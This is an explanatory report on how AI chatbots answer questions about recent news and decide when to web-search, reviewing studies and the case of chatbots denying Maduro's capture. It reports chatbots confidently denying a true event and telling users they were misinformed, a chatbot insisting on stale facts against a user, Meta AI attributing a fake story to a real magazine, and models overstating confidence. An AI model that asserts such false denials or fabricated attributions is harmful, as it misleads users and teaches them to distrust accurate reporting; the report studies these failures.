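Perplexity replied that credible reporting and official records did not support the question's premise. It said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims the user was seeing probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

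### No record, no event, or a misinformed user

The reply "I have no record of this" describes the model's own knowledge. Any model whose training data ended before the raid could have given it truthfully.

ChatGPT had almost no basis for saying "This did not happen." The version Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so its training data would contain no reports of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place. The absence of reports was therefore no evidence either way. The only evidence was that such events are rare, which counted against the story, and that somebody was asking about it, which counted slightly in favour.

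Telling the user "You have been misinformed" goes further still, because it is a claim about what the user has read. ChatGPT had not seen any of the headlines or posts it blamed, much as Gemini 3 had no real evidence that Karpathy's articles were fake. A user who had just read the Associated Press story would have learned from the reply to distrust that story.

A model may reasonably rate a story like this as probably false. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer lost 3 points, searching scored 0.6 on average. An assistant that puts the chance that the story is false at 90% would average the same score by denying it without searching. So it should search unless it puts that chance above 90%, and the threshold is higher if a wrong denial also turns the user against accurate reporting.

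Claude at first described only its own knowledge, in line with Anthropic's instruction neither to confirm nor to deny such claims. It then searched and gave the user an answer. A careful assistant could still have questioned whether the raid was an "invasion". One Slashdot reader argued that it was not, since no tanks had crossed the border. An answer could confirm the capture and note that people disagreed about the word.

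### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff and warned readers that chatbots may be out of date. Marcus, whom Wired quoted, made a similar argument about language models that work without other tools.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search. OpenAI tells customers that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what they ask. The Tow Center therefore argues that failing to search on a plain question about current events is "a product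 defect", and that Wired's advice makes users responsible for a decision they can't see.

The retest shows that ChatGPT could have found the answer, but it doesn't explain why it failed on the Saturday morning. Its answers had already changed by that afternoon, when Slashdot readers got correct replies. Marcus, trying it a couple of hours after Wired, thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. OpenAI may have corrected this one subject by hand, as Meta did after the Trump shooting, or the growing number of news stories may have made the system more likely to search. If OpenAI did correct it by hand, the right answer on 5 January is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would handle the next surprise. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search.

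ChatGPT was not reliably right by 5 January either. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published that day, describes a journalist's test of four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but presented the reports as speculative. When the journalist asked whether the capture was legal, it replied that Trump was not the sitting president. The article gives the model's cutoff as the end of August 2025, seven months after Trump took office, so this is the kind of mistake Anthropic's election paragraph is meant to prevent.

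Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that Perplexity used less computing power on the query, so the answer could have come from old data. If so, the more extraordinary an event is, the less the system will check it, because a sincere question about it looks more like a hoax. The explanation accounts for a stale answer, but not for telling the user that the story was probably misinformation.

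Wired was right that a model answering from memory will miss the news, but ChatGPT could have missed it without denying the raid. Claude also had a cutoff, and its first reply, before any search, made no false statement about Venezuela. Even if the defect the Tow Center found were impossible to fix, OpenAI and Perplexity could train their assistants to say "I have no record of this" and stop there.

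### OpenAI's own standard

OpenAI's published rules for its models, which it calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), include a guideline to express uncertainty. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro expressed none. In the version of the rules dated 27 October 2025, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect them.

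In August 2026, OpenAI referred reporters from NPR, the American broadcaster, to a line in the latest version: "the assistant should focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". The line continues with an instruction to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. That is useful for a question about vaccines, because the training data includes decades of research. But a model has no reliable sources on an event from the same morning until it searches, so the line helps only if the assistant has already determined that it needs to search. Anthropic's rule is more specific, because it covers what Claude should do with a claim it can't check.

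### A dead pope and other old answers

Wired asked one question on one morning, but *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a much larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters), had already found chatbots giving outdated answers about less dramatic events. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists working in 14 languages then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and whether they separated opinion from fact.

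After Pope Francis died in April, ChatGPT still named him as pope when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked, and Copilot and Gemini did the same when the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO asked, according to RNZ (2025). Some answers also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports. These users hadn't mentioned a death or an election, so the errors didn't come from rejecting a surprising claim.

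Answers to questions about changing facts were generally worse. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" also had a significant problem, and that question is hard because it calls for judgement.

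Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not done so. GPB's reviewer called this a logical error. ChatGPT later made the same error in January, when it denied Maduro's capture because its training data didn't mention it.

The study's best-known figure is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Only 20% had a significant accuracy problem, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false, let alone out of date. Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%, largely because of Gemini, which had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The study may have added to these problems by beginning each question with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The reviewers also worked for those broadcasters,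 which have an interest in how chatbots treat their journalism. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

The chatbots refused to answer 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters added. That is about 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round.

### Fewer refusals and more falsehoods

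NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, measured a much larger fall in refusals. It audits leading chatbots by asking them about false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds the share of correct answers (the remainder) and the average score under the earlier rule.

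| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −0.03 | −0.40 |

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots stopped citing their cutoffs and began answering from whatever they found online, including sites that propagandists had set up for chatbots to use. But they also rejected more false claims than before. The 2025 chatbots were better only if repeating a falsehood does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For most news about wars and elections, the harm is surely greater than that, so the older chatbots, which refused to answer more often, were better.

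The comparison uses only two months, and the results depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard picks. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time that month, barely more often than in August 2024. In August 2025, the rate was 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) covers the month of the Maduro test and reports that eleven chatbots, tested on ten false claims, repeated them more than 28% of the time. The audits also can't separate the effect of search from other changes to the models over the year.

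Another limit of these audits is that they test only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro would have been a model answer if the raid had been a hoax. Perplexity rejected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder, and five months after that it made the opposite mistake and rejected a true claim.

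### Same-day news with search switched on

A month after the raid, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on true news. The researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories published between 9 and 22 February, with help from Gemini 3 Flash, and usually asked them within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, average accuracy fell by about 16 points.

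Switching off search lowered accuracy on the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could still work out many of the answers from older knowledge.

With search on, the chatbots rarely gave outdated information. The researchers attributed only 27 of 1,497 errors mainly to old information or confused dates, though they think more errors in other categories also had these causes. In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot had found no useful source or the wrong one. For a Hindi story reporting that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, models answered 10–12%, a figure they had found on English pages. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, about ten points lower than for any other language.

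Unlike Wired's question, the study's prompts stated the date and asked for sources, both of which probably encouraged the chatbots to search. The study therefore measures how well chatbots answer when they have good reason to search, whereas ChatGPT's failure in January apparently occurred when it had to decide whether to search. Researchers have since measured how often assistants search without being told to.

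Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in some questions to make the premise false. One question asked what share of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", when the figure in the story came from a different organisation. Four models answered 100 such questions each. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false premise 20% of the time and GPT-5 64%. GPT-5 has the same stated cutoff, September 2024, as the ChatGPT version that denied the raid. So OpenAI can't fix such denials simply by making its models more willing to believe users, because with search on they already accept too many false premises.

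Detecting a false premise didn't always lead to a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 78% of the false premises but chose the right option only 46% of the time. Grok 4 detected 59% but chose the right option 70% of the time, apparently because its searches often turned up the correct facts. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so ordinary users probably meet such failures less often. The questions were also all in English and came from only four days.

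### When the search results are false

In June 2026, Russian forces shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes asking chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Like Wired's question, this one asks why a shocking act happened and assumes that it did. This time "you have been misinformed" was the correct reply, and all six chatbots pointed out the false premise. An assistant can't tell from the wording which of the two questions has a false premise, so it has to search.

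NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots, all with web access, on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. An answer counted as a success if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. Google objected that such queries are rare and that some of the "failed" answers still gave users helpful context.

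One of Meta AI's answers shows why NPR cared about how answers begin. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

The quality of an answer depended partly on what the chatbot found. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in those that succeeded. Breaking news is especially risky because false claims can spread before anyone has published a reliable account, as NewsGuard (2025) found during the Israel–Iran war. In the Maduro case, major news organisations had already reported the capture when Wired asked the chatbots about it, but forgeries soon circulated alongside the true reports.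 EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some widely shared pictures to Google's image tools. An assistant shown one of these pictures would have had to identify it as fake without denying that the capture had happened.

NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines. The first page of search results left a falsehood entirely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries that some search engines put above their links did worse than the links. This weakens the case for chatbots telling users to search for themselves, because on these questions those users would have been more likely to find only the false story.

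### Errors later in 2026

At least one user reported the Maduro error after January. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on a personal blog, describes a chatbot that insisted Maduro was still in Caracas and still president after US forces had taken him to New York for trial. The chatbot had just conceded a similar argument. This single account doesn't show how common the problem was.

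The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) kept a more systematic record. From February, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims they were checking, just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, most about pictures and videos. In one case, Grok wrongly attributed a remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but then stated that Mamdani was not the mayor. Grok 4's training data ends about a year before he won the election, so the new error was probably due to outdated information.

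OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the API, which is not how most people use their chatbots. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website rejected the same false claims when it retested them. The objection is partly fair, but people who use other companies' products built on the API do get those answers. Full Fact also reported the number of errors but not the number of questions asked, so its figures don't give an error rate.

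For a separate benchmark, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports many accurate answers, but also cases where a chatbot presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Some questions covered topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Someone who asks what identification to bring to a polling station may not find out that the answer was old until they get there, whereas someone who asked about the raid on Caracas could check the answer against any newspaper's front page.

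## Deciding when to search: four studies

ChatGPT had a search tool but apparently didn't use it on the morning it denied Nicolás Maduro's capture. Two days later it searched and answered the same question correctly. Outsiders can't see how such a system decides when to search, but they can give several models the same questions, count the searches and check whether searching improves the answers.

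### A thousand prompts and four models

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations donated by 613 people, who had requested copies of their chat histories under EU data protection law. The histories contain 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, made up of about 845,000 exchanges. The assistants searched in roughly 6% of those exchanges, and that share has risen over time on all four services. Searches were most common on topics such as travel, weather and shopping, and least common on topics such as programming and mathematics. On ChatGPT, health questions triggered far fewer searches than travel questions, although an outdated answer about health can do more harm.

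These figures can't be used to rank the assistants, because their users ask about different things. The researchers therefore sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations to four models through the companies' APIs, with search available. A language model then scored the answers for factual accuracy from 1 to 5. When a model had searched, the researchers also ran the same prompt with search switched off.

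| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it chose not to search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Half of the prompts had originally made ChatGPT search, so 14% and 83% are not everyday search rates. In the donated conversations, Claude searched less often than the other three assistants, in under 3% of exchanges. But 140 and 825 are too far apart to both be right for identical prompts.

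Searching clearly improved accuracy for three of the models. Claude's answers became slightly less accurate and relevant, but more complete. This doesn't mean that Claude searches badly, because its 825 prompts must include many that it could have answered well from memory, whereas GPT-5.3-chat probably searched only when the need was obvious.

All four models scored best on the prompts they chose not to search for, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the researchers didn't force a search on those prompts to see whether the answers would have improved. The study can detect needless searches but not missed ones, and missed searches produce stale answers. GPT-5.3-chat didn't search on 860 prompts, and some of its answers to them may have been out of date.

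The scores are rough. Three people checked 30 answers, and the language model's accuracy score was within one point of their median 67% of the time. The people's own scores were also usually within a point of each other, but they agreed hardly more than they would have by chance. The gains of 0.5 to 0.7 points for three models are probably real, but Claude's loss of 0.12 points is much weaker evidence of a real change.

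### Swapping OpenAI's search instructions

A developer can use the system prompt to ask a model to search more, as Anthropic apparently does with its "search first" section. To test how much such instructions affect searching, the researchers took the search instructions for three OpenAI models from leaked system prompts, put them in a common format, and gave each set to all three models.

The instructions for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, are the strictest about searching. The model must browse for any question that could benefit from up-to-date or niche information, and whenever it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current. The instructions end by telling it to "err on the side of over-browsing". If a user asks for a picture of the current president, the model must first check who that is. This also covers requests like the letter to the prime minister, where the user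 never asks who holds the office.

GPT-4.1-mini has four short rules. It should search for local information, for obscure details, when a small mistake or outdated information would have serious consequences, and whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be old.

GPT-5.3-chat has the longest set, with nine reasons to search. They include questions about prices, election results, government office-holders and anything else that could have changed. It also lists occasions not to search, such as greetings, creative writing and translating text the user has supplied.

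The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts each model searched for under each set.

| Instructions written for | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 407 | 478 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 145 | 417 | 640 |
| o4-mini | 169 | 440 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat did with the same instructions. Changing the instructions moved a model's count by at most 162 prompts, while replacing GPT-5.3-chat with o4-mini under the same instructions raised it by 338 to 495. The gap between GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini was smaller, at 71 to 223 prompts.

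This is probably because the instructions leave the main judgement to the model, which has to decide whether a question "could benefit" from newer information or whether its own answer is uncertain. Training shapes how it decides. If GPT-5.3-chat is confident of an answer, an instruction to search when uncertain has no effect. In the donated conversations, reasoning models like o4-mini also searched more than the other models on the same service.

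The experiment covers three models from one company, and all three sets of instructions encourage searching. The researchers didn't test a stricter instruction, such as to search before answering any question about the present. Still, a developer who adds a paragraph about searching should count the searches afterwards, because the paragraph may have had very little effect.

### Questions whose answers have changed

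*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) uses short factual questions that, unlike most real prompts, have an agreed right answer. The August 2026 revision tests four models on two sets of questions. The first has 783 questions about a stated time in the past, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. The answers can't change, and all of them predate the models' cutoffs. For the second set, Kale rewrote some of these questions in the present tense ("Who was the CEO in 2021?" became "Who is the current CEO?") and kept the 288 whose answers had changed since the cutoffs.

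Nothing in the prompts encouraged the models to search, and they could do so at most twice per question.

| Model | Past facts, no search | Past facts, search available | Changed facts, search available | How often it searched for changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 91% |

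When a model didn't search for a changed fact, it was always wrong. These missed searches account for about two fifths of GPT-5 mini's errors on changed facts and less than a fifth of Sonnet 4.6's. The remaining errors happened despite a search, often because the model's query was too vague or the page it found was old.

The search rates of 88% to 94% may be higher than users would see, because Kale added words such as "currently" to many questions. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested how much such words matter, using questions beyond the models' stored knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a year, a month or a word like "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the questions with these time words and 2% of those without. The list of time words was crude, and the researchers drew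 it up after seeing the results, but the pattern fits the earlier cases. A request for help with a letter to the finance minister, for example, contains no time word to prompt a search.

The models also searched for most of the past facts. Haiku 4.5 searched for 87% of them, nearly as often as for the changed ones, and GPT-5 mini for 78%. Most of these searches were worth doing, because the models often couldn't recall facts that they could in principle have answered from memory. Searching turned 295 of Haiku's wrong answers into right ones and 33 of its right answers into wrong ones. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 246 and 26.

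For the changed facts, Kale compared the models' own decisions about when to search with a simple program that searched Google for every question. The model summarised the titles and snippets of the top two results, then answered from the summary. Accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points, depending on the model, to between 85% and 91%.

The models had failed to search for only 6% to 13% of the questions, so most of that gain must have come from something other than searching every time. Google may have returned better results than the search tools built into the models. The test also suits the program well, because Kale chose questions whose answers should appear in the first one or two results. Questions that take several searches would be much harder for it.

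Kale also asked the models how confident they were about the past facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a gap of 10 points. The gap grew from 8 to 14 points without search to 17 to 27 points with search available, even though accuracy improved.

Kale's results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that search makes models overconfident. GPT-5 got 91% of the past facts right with search, so even if it had claimed complete certainty every time, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have been only 9 points. The reported gap was 17. The other three models' gaps are also larger than overconfidence alone could produce. Either the models also gave low confidence to many right answers, or the calculation covered a different set of answers. Either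 way, an app that uses a model's stated confidence to decide whether to search should ask for it before the model has access to search.

### Searching for what nobody knows

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Apple, examines over-searching, which means searching when it can't improve the answer. It uses 594 unanswerable questions. Some have no answer yet, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" A model can work that out from today's date, and searching can only bring up predictions and news about the preparations. Other questions have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, such as which Georgia the user means.

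They matched these with 594 similar questions that do have answers. The World Cup question is paired with "Where was the last world cup held?", and the answer key gives Qatar. That answer was correct when the researchers wrote it but went out of date with the 2026 tournament. The unanswerable question will become answerable in the summer of 2030, and from then on an assistant should search for the winner.

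Nine models answered all the questions with and without a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. In a second experiment, which is closer to how assistants work, six of the models searched the live web. Their accuracy rose from 59.8% to 72.3%, and their correct abstention fell from about 52.5% to 46.5%. The grading may exaggerate the loss a little, because a reply that expressed doubt but went on searching counted as a failure to abstain, and only models with search could be penalised this way.

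Search can make models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer, because people write mostly about what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when every retrieved document contained such a sign, and at most 20% of the time when none did.

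One of the paper's examples is a request for the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, the model Kimi K2 replied that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania.

Xie and colleagues measure the cost of searching with a figure they call Tokens Per Correctness. They first work out a cost for each question:

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

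They then add up the totals for all the questions and divide by the number of correct responses, counting a correct abstention as correct. Suppose that for each question a model reads 1,000 tokens (counted as 250), writes 100 (counted as 100) and searches once (counted as 500). Each question comes to 850. If half the responses are correct, the result is 1,700 per correct response. Search doubled the average across the nine models from 382 to 765.

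The real increase is probably larger. The researchers counted each search as 500 tokens, based on a price of $5 per 1,000 searches and a model priced at $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, nearly 17 times their figure. A figure of 500 would be right for a model priced at $10 per million. The measure also leaves out delay and treats a false answer as no worse than an unnecessary abstention.

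Most of the benefit comes from the first few searches. With no search, 57.4% of o4-mini's responses were correct. This rose to 59.9% with one search allowed and 60.9% with three, then fell to 60.1% with nineteen. Over the same range, the cost per correct response rose from 722 to about 9,100. Models in Kale's tests also did worse on questions for which they searched twice. The second search may not have caused this, because a model is more likely to search again when the first attempt has failed.

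The lost abstention is fairly easy to recover. When the researchers added two sentences to the prompt, warning that the question might be unanswerable and allowing "I don't know", correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2% in six models with the Wikipedia tool. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter. Adding worked examples raised abstention further, to 63.4%, but slightly lowered accuracy.

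### Whether a search is needed, useful and affordable

A model may need help and still gain nothing from searching, because the search finds nothing useful. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore divide the decision into three questions:

- **Need:** Is the model's answer without the tool good enough?
- **Usefulness:** How much does the score change when the model uses the tool?
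- **Affordability:** Is that gain worth the price? If the budget allows only 20 searches, the best policy is to spend them on the 20 questions with the largest gains.

To measure these, the researchers had seven models describe 500 people, places, products and other things that ChatGPT users had mentioned, many of them obscure. Each model answered once without search, once with search required, and once with search optional. The score is the share of an answer's claims that another model judged correct. The last column shows the best possible score, which the researchers calculated afterwards by taking the better of the first two answers to each question.

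| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Deciding for itself | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When allowed to decide whether to search, Mistral never did and Llama always did. For all seven models, always searching scored at least as well as following the model's own choices. The best possible score is slightly inflated because it comes from picking the better of two answers, and some answers are right by luck. Even allowing for that, the models could have done much better.

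Search improved GPT-OSS-120B's answers in 44% of cases where the model needed help, but made them worse in 32% of cases where they were already nearly perfect. Some of those declines are due to chance, because a nearly perfect score has more room to fall than to rise.

When asked whether they needed help, the models often gave answers that matched neither their actual need nor what they did next. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes searched after stating that it needed no help. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a price per search and a total budget, they often overspent and used many of their searches on questions where searching helped little.

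A small classifier did somewhat better. It uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model needs help, much like the probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained to find outdated facts. With searches limited to 40% of the questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.71 when the classifier chose the questions and 0.67 when Gemma chose them. Classifiers that predicted whether a search would be useful were less reliable, probably because that also depends on what the search returns.

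### Always searching or searching when unsure

"Search when unsure" is a sensible rule for facts that don't change. In Kale's tests without search, the models' confidence about past facts was within 8 to 14 points of their accuracy on average. A model that is confident about who led Mozambique in 1996 is usually right and can answer without making the user wait for a search.

The rule fails for facts that may have changed, because a model's confidence doesn't reflect events after its training. The assistant should search for these facts however sure it is. But the 95% success rate in the earlier calculations is too high for these searches, since models in Kale's tests that searched for a changed fact got it right only 67% to 78% of the time.

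For the post discussed earlier, which changes hands every five years, the chance that a model's answer from memory is out of date is 8% for Claude Opus 5 and 30% for Haiku 4.5. Suppose that a search gives the right answer 95% of the time if the holder is the same and 78% of the time if the holder has changed. With a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, searching is then worth up to 0.80 points for Haiku but only 0.07 for Opus. If the delay and expense of a search subtract 0.2 points, Haiku should search and Opus should answer from memory.

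But the post may change hands faster than Opus assumes. If it gets a new holder every year, skipping the search loses about 0.73 points, while an unnecessary search for the slower post loses 0.13. Always searching is therefore better if more than about one post in six changes hands that quickly. A developer with good figures on turnover could do better than a blanket rule, but most won't have them.

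Kale puts search fees at about one cent per question, not counting the tokens the model reads. Delay depends more on how the assistant searches. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT used about three queries per prompt and sent several at once, while Claude sent its queries one after another. Each extra round adds to the user's wait, so limiting simple questions to one to three rounds would save time, and the results for o4-mini suggest that it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

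A more serious objection is that search makes models less likely to abstain when they should, but for most uses this doesn't outweigh the benefit. In the live web experiment, accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.5 points and correct abstention fell by about 6. If the new right answers replaced wrong ones, then under the same 3-point penalty search gains 0.50 points per answerable question and loses 0.18 per unanswerable one. Searching every time would then score higher than not searching unless nearly three quarters of the questions were unanswerable. If the new right answers replaced "I don't know", the gain is only 0.125, and search scores higher only when fewer than about two fifths of the questions are unanswerable. Few assistants receive that many unanswerable questions, and reminding the model that it may abstain reduces the loss.

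The rule also needs a limit for events that haven't happened yet. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found that search consistently helped predictions about economics and sport but was often neutral or harmful for politics, science and technology. An assistant should compare the date of an event with today's date before it searches. If a user asks who won the 2030 World Cup before the final has been played, the assistant can tell from the date alone that there is no winner yet. If the user asks who a current minister is, the assistant can infer from the date only that its memory may be out of date, so it has to search.

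## Searching and still giving the old answer

An assistant that correctly decides to search can still give an outdated answer. In Kale's tests, models often got changed facts wrong even after searching. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, recorded which pages each model opened after searching and checked whether the pages it cited agreed with its reply.

### One search and no page opened

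In one test, the prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over from him on 1 March. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, searched once and got 18 results. It opened none of them and replied that the claim was accurate, citing an article on PayPal's website.

Researchers can tell when a model opened no page because its search tool logs each step. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists opening a page and searching within one as separate actions.

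Luna's query probably contributed to the error. It was limited to PayPal's website and included Chriss's name, so it was likely to return pages about Chriss. The article Luna cited was out of date but supported the claim, so a user who clicked the link would have found what looked like confirmation.

### How the researchers built the test

The latest developer-reported training cutoff among the tested models was 16 February 2026, so the researchers kept only facts that changed after that date. They also dropped changes announced before 1 February, because a model could have read about them in advance.

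A program extracted the old and new value of each fact from a primary source. For football and basketball transfers, it used the summary box on the player's Wikipedia page and checked it against Wikidata. For medicines, it compared the current US drug label, sentence by sentence, with the last version before the cutoff and used any new clause as the fact. A language model rewrote these clauses as short claims, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

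They withdrew eight of the first 233 facts because of errors or ambiguities. The remaining 225 cover drug labels (62), company finances (52), sports transfers (47), deaths (43), changes of senior company officers (13) and cancer classifications of chemicals (8). Without search, Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about these facts, so it could guess some of the changes.

The researchers tested models in two settings. In the first, Luna used OpenAI's search. It searched in all 1,747 runs where search was available, so none of its errors in those runs came from failing to search. In the second, seven configurations (Luna and six of open models) received the same ten stored results for each fact, whatever query they wrote, and could open the listed pages. If the page with the right answer was missing, the researchers added it.

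Some prompts were open questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Others were claim checks, which named the old or new club and asked whether the claim was accurate. A third type was a fact sheet with one outdated line among true ones.

| Model | Searches where it opened no page | Correct on open questions | Correct on claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, OpenAI's own search | 54% | 94% | 98% |
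| Luna, stored results | 10% | 92% | 90% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13% | 94% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 92% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 57% | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 86% | 85% |

(The accuracy figures leave out replies in which the model abstained.)

### What a snippet leaves out

With the stored results, the models that usually opened pages did much better on claim checks than the ones that usually didn't, but the difference was smaller on open questions. Claim checks may be harder to answer from snippets because the question already contains the old name, and a snippet that repeats that name looks like proof.

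Luna is an exception. With OpenAI's search, it answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of runs and still got 97.5% of claim checks right. The snippets may have been better in that setup, where Luna wrote its own queries and received about 23 results per search. An assistant doesn't need to open a page when a snippet contains the current answer and nothing contradicts it.

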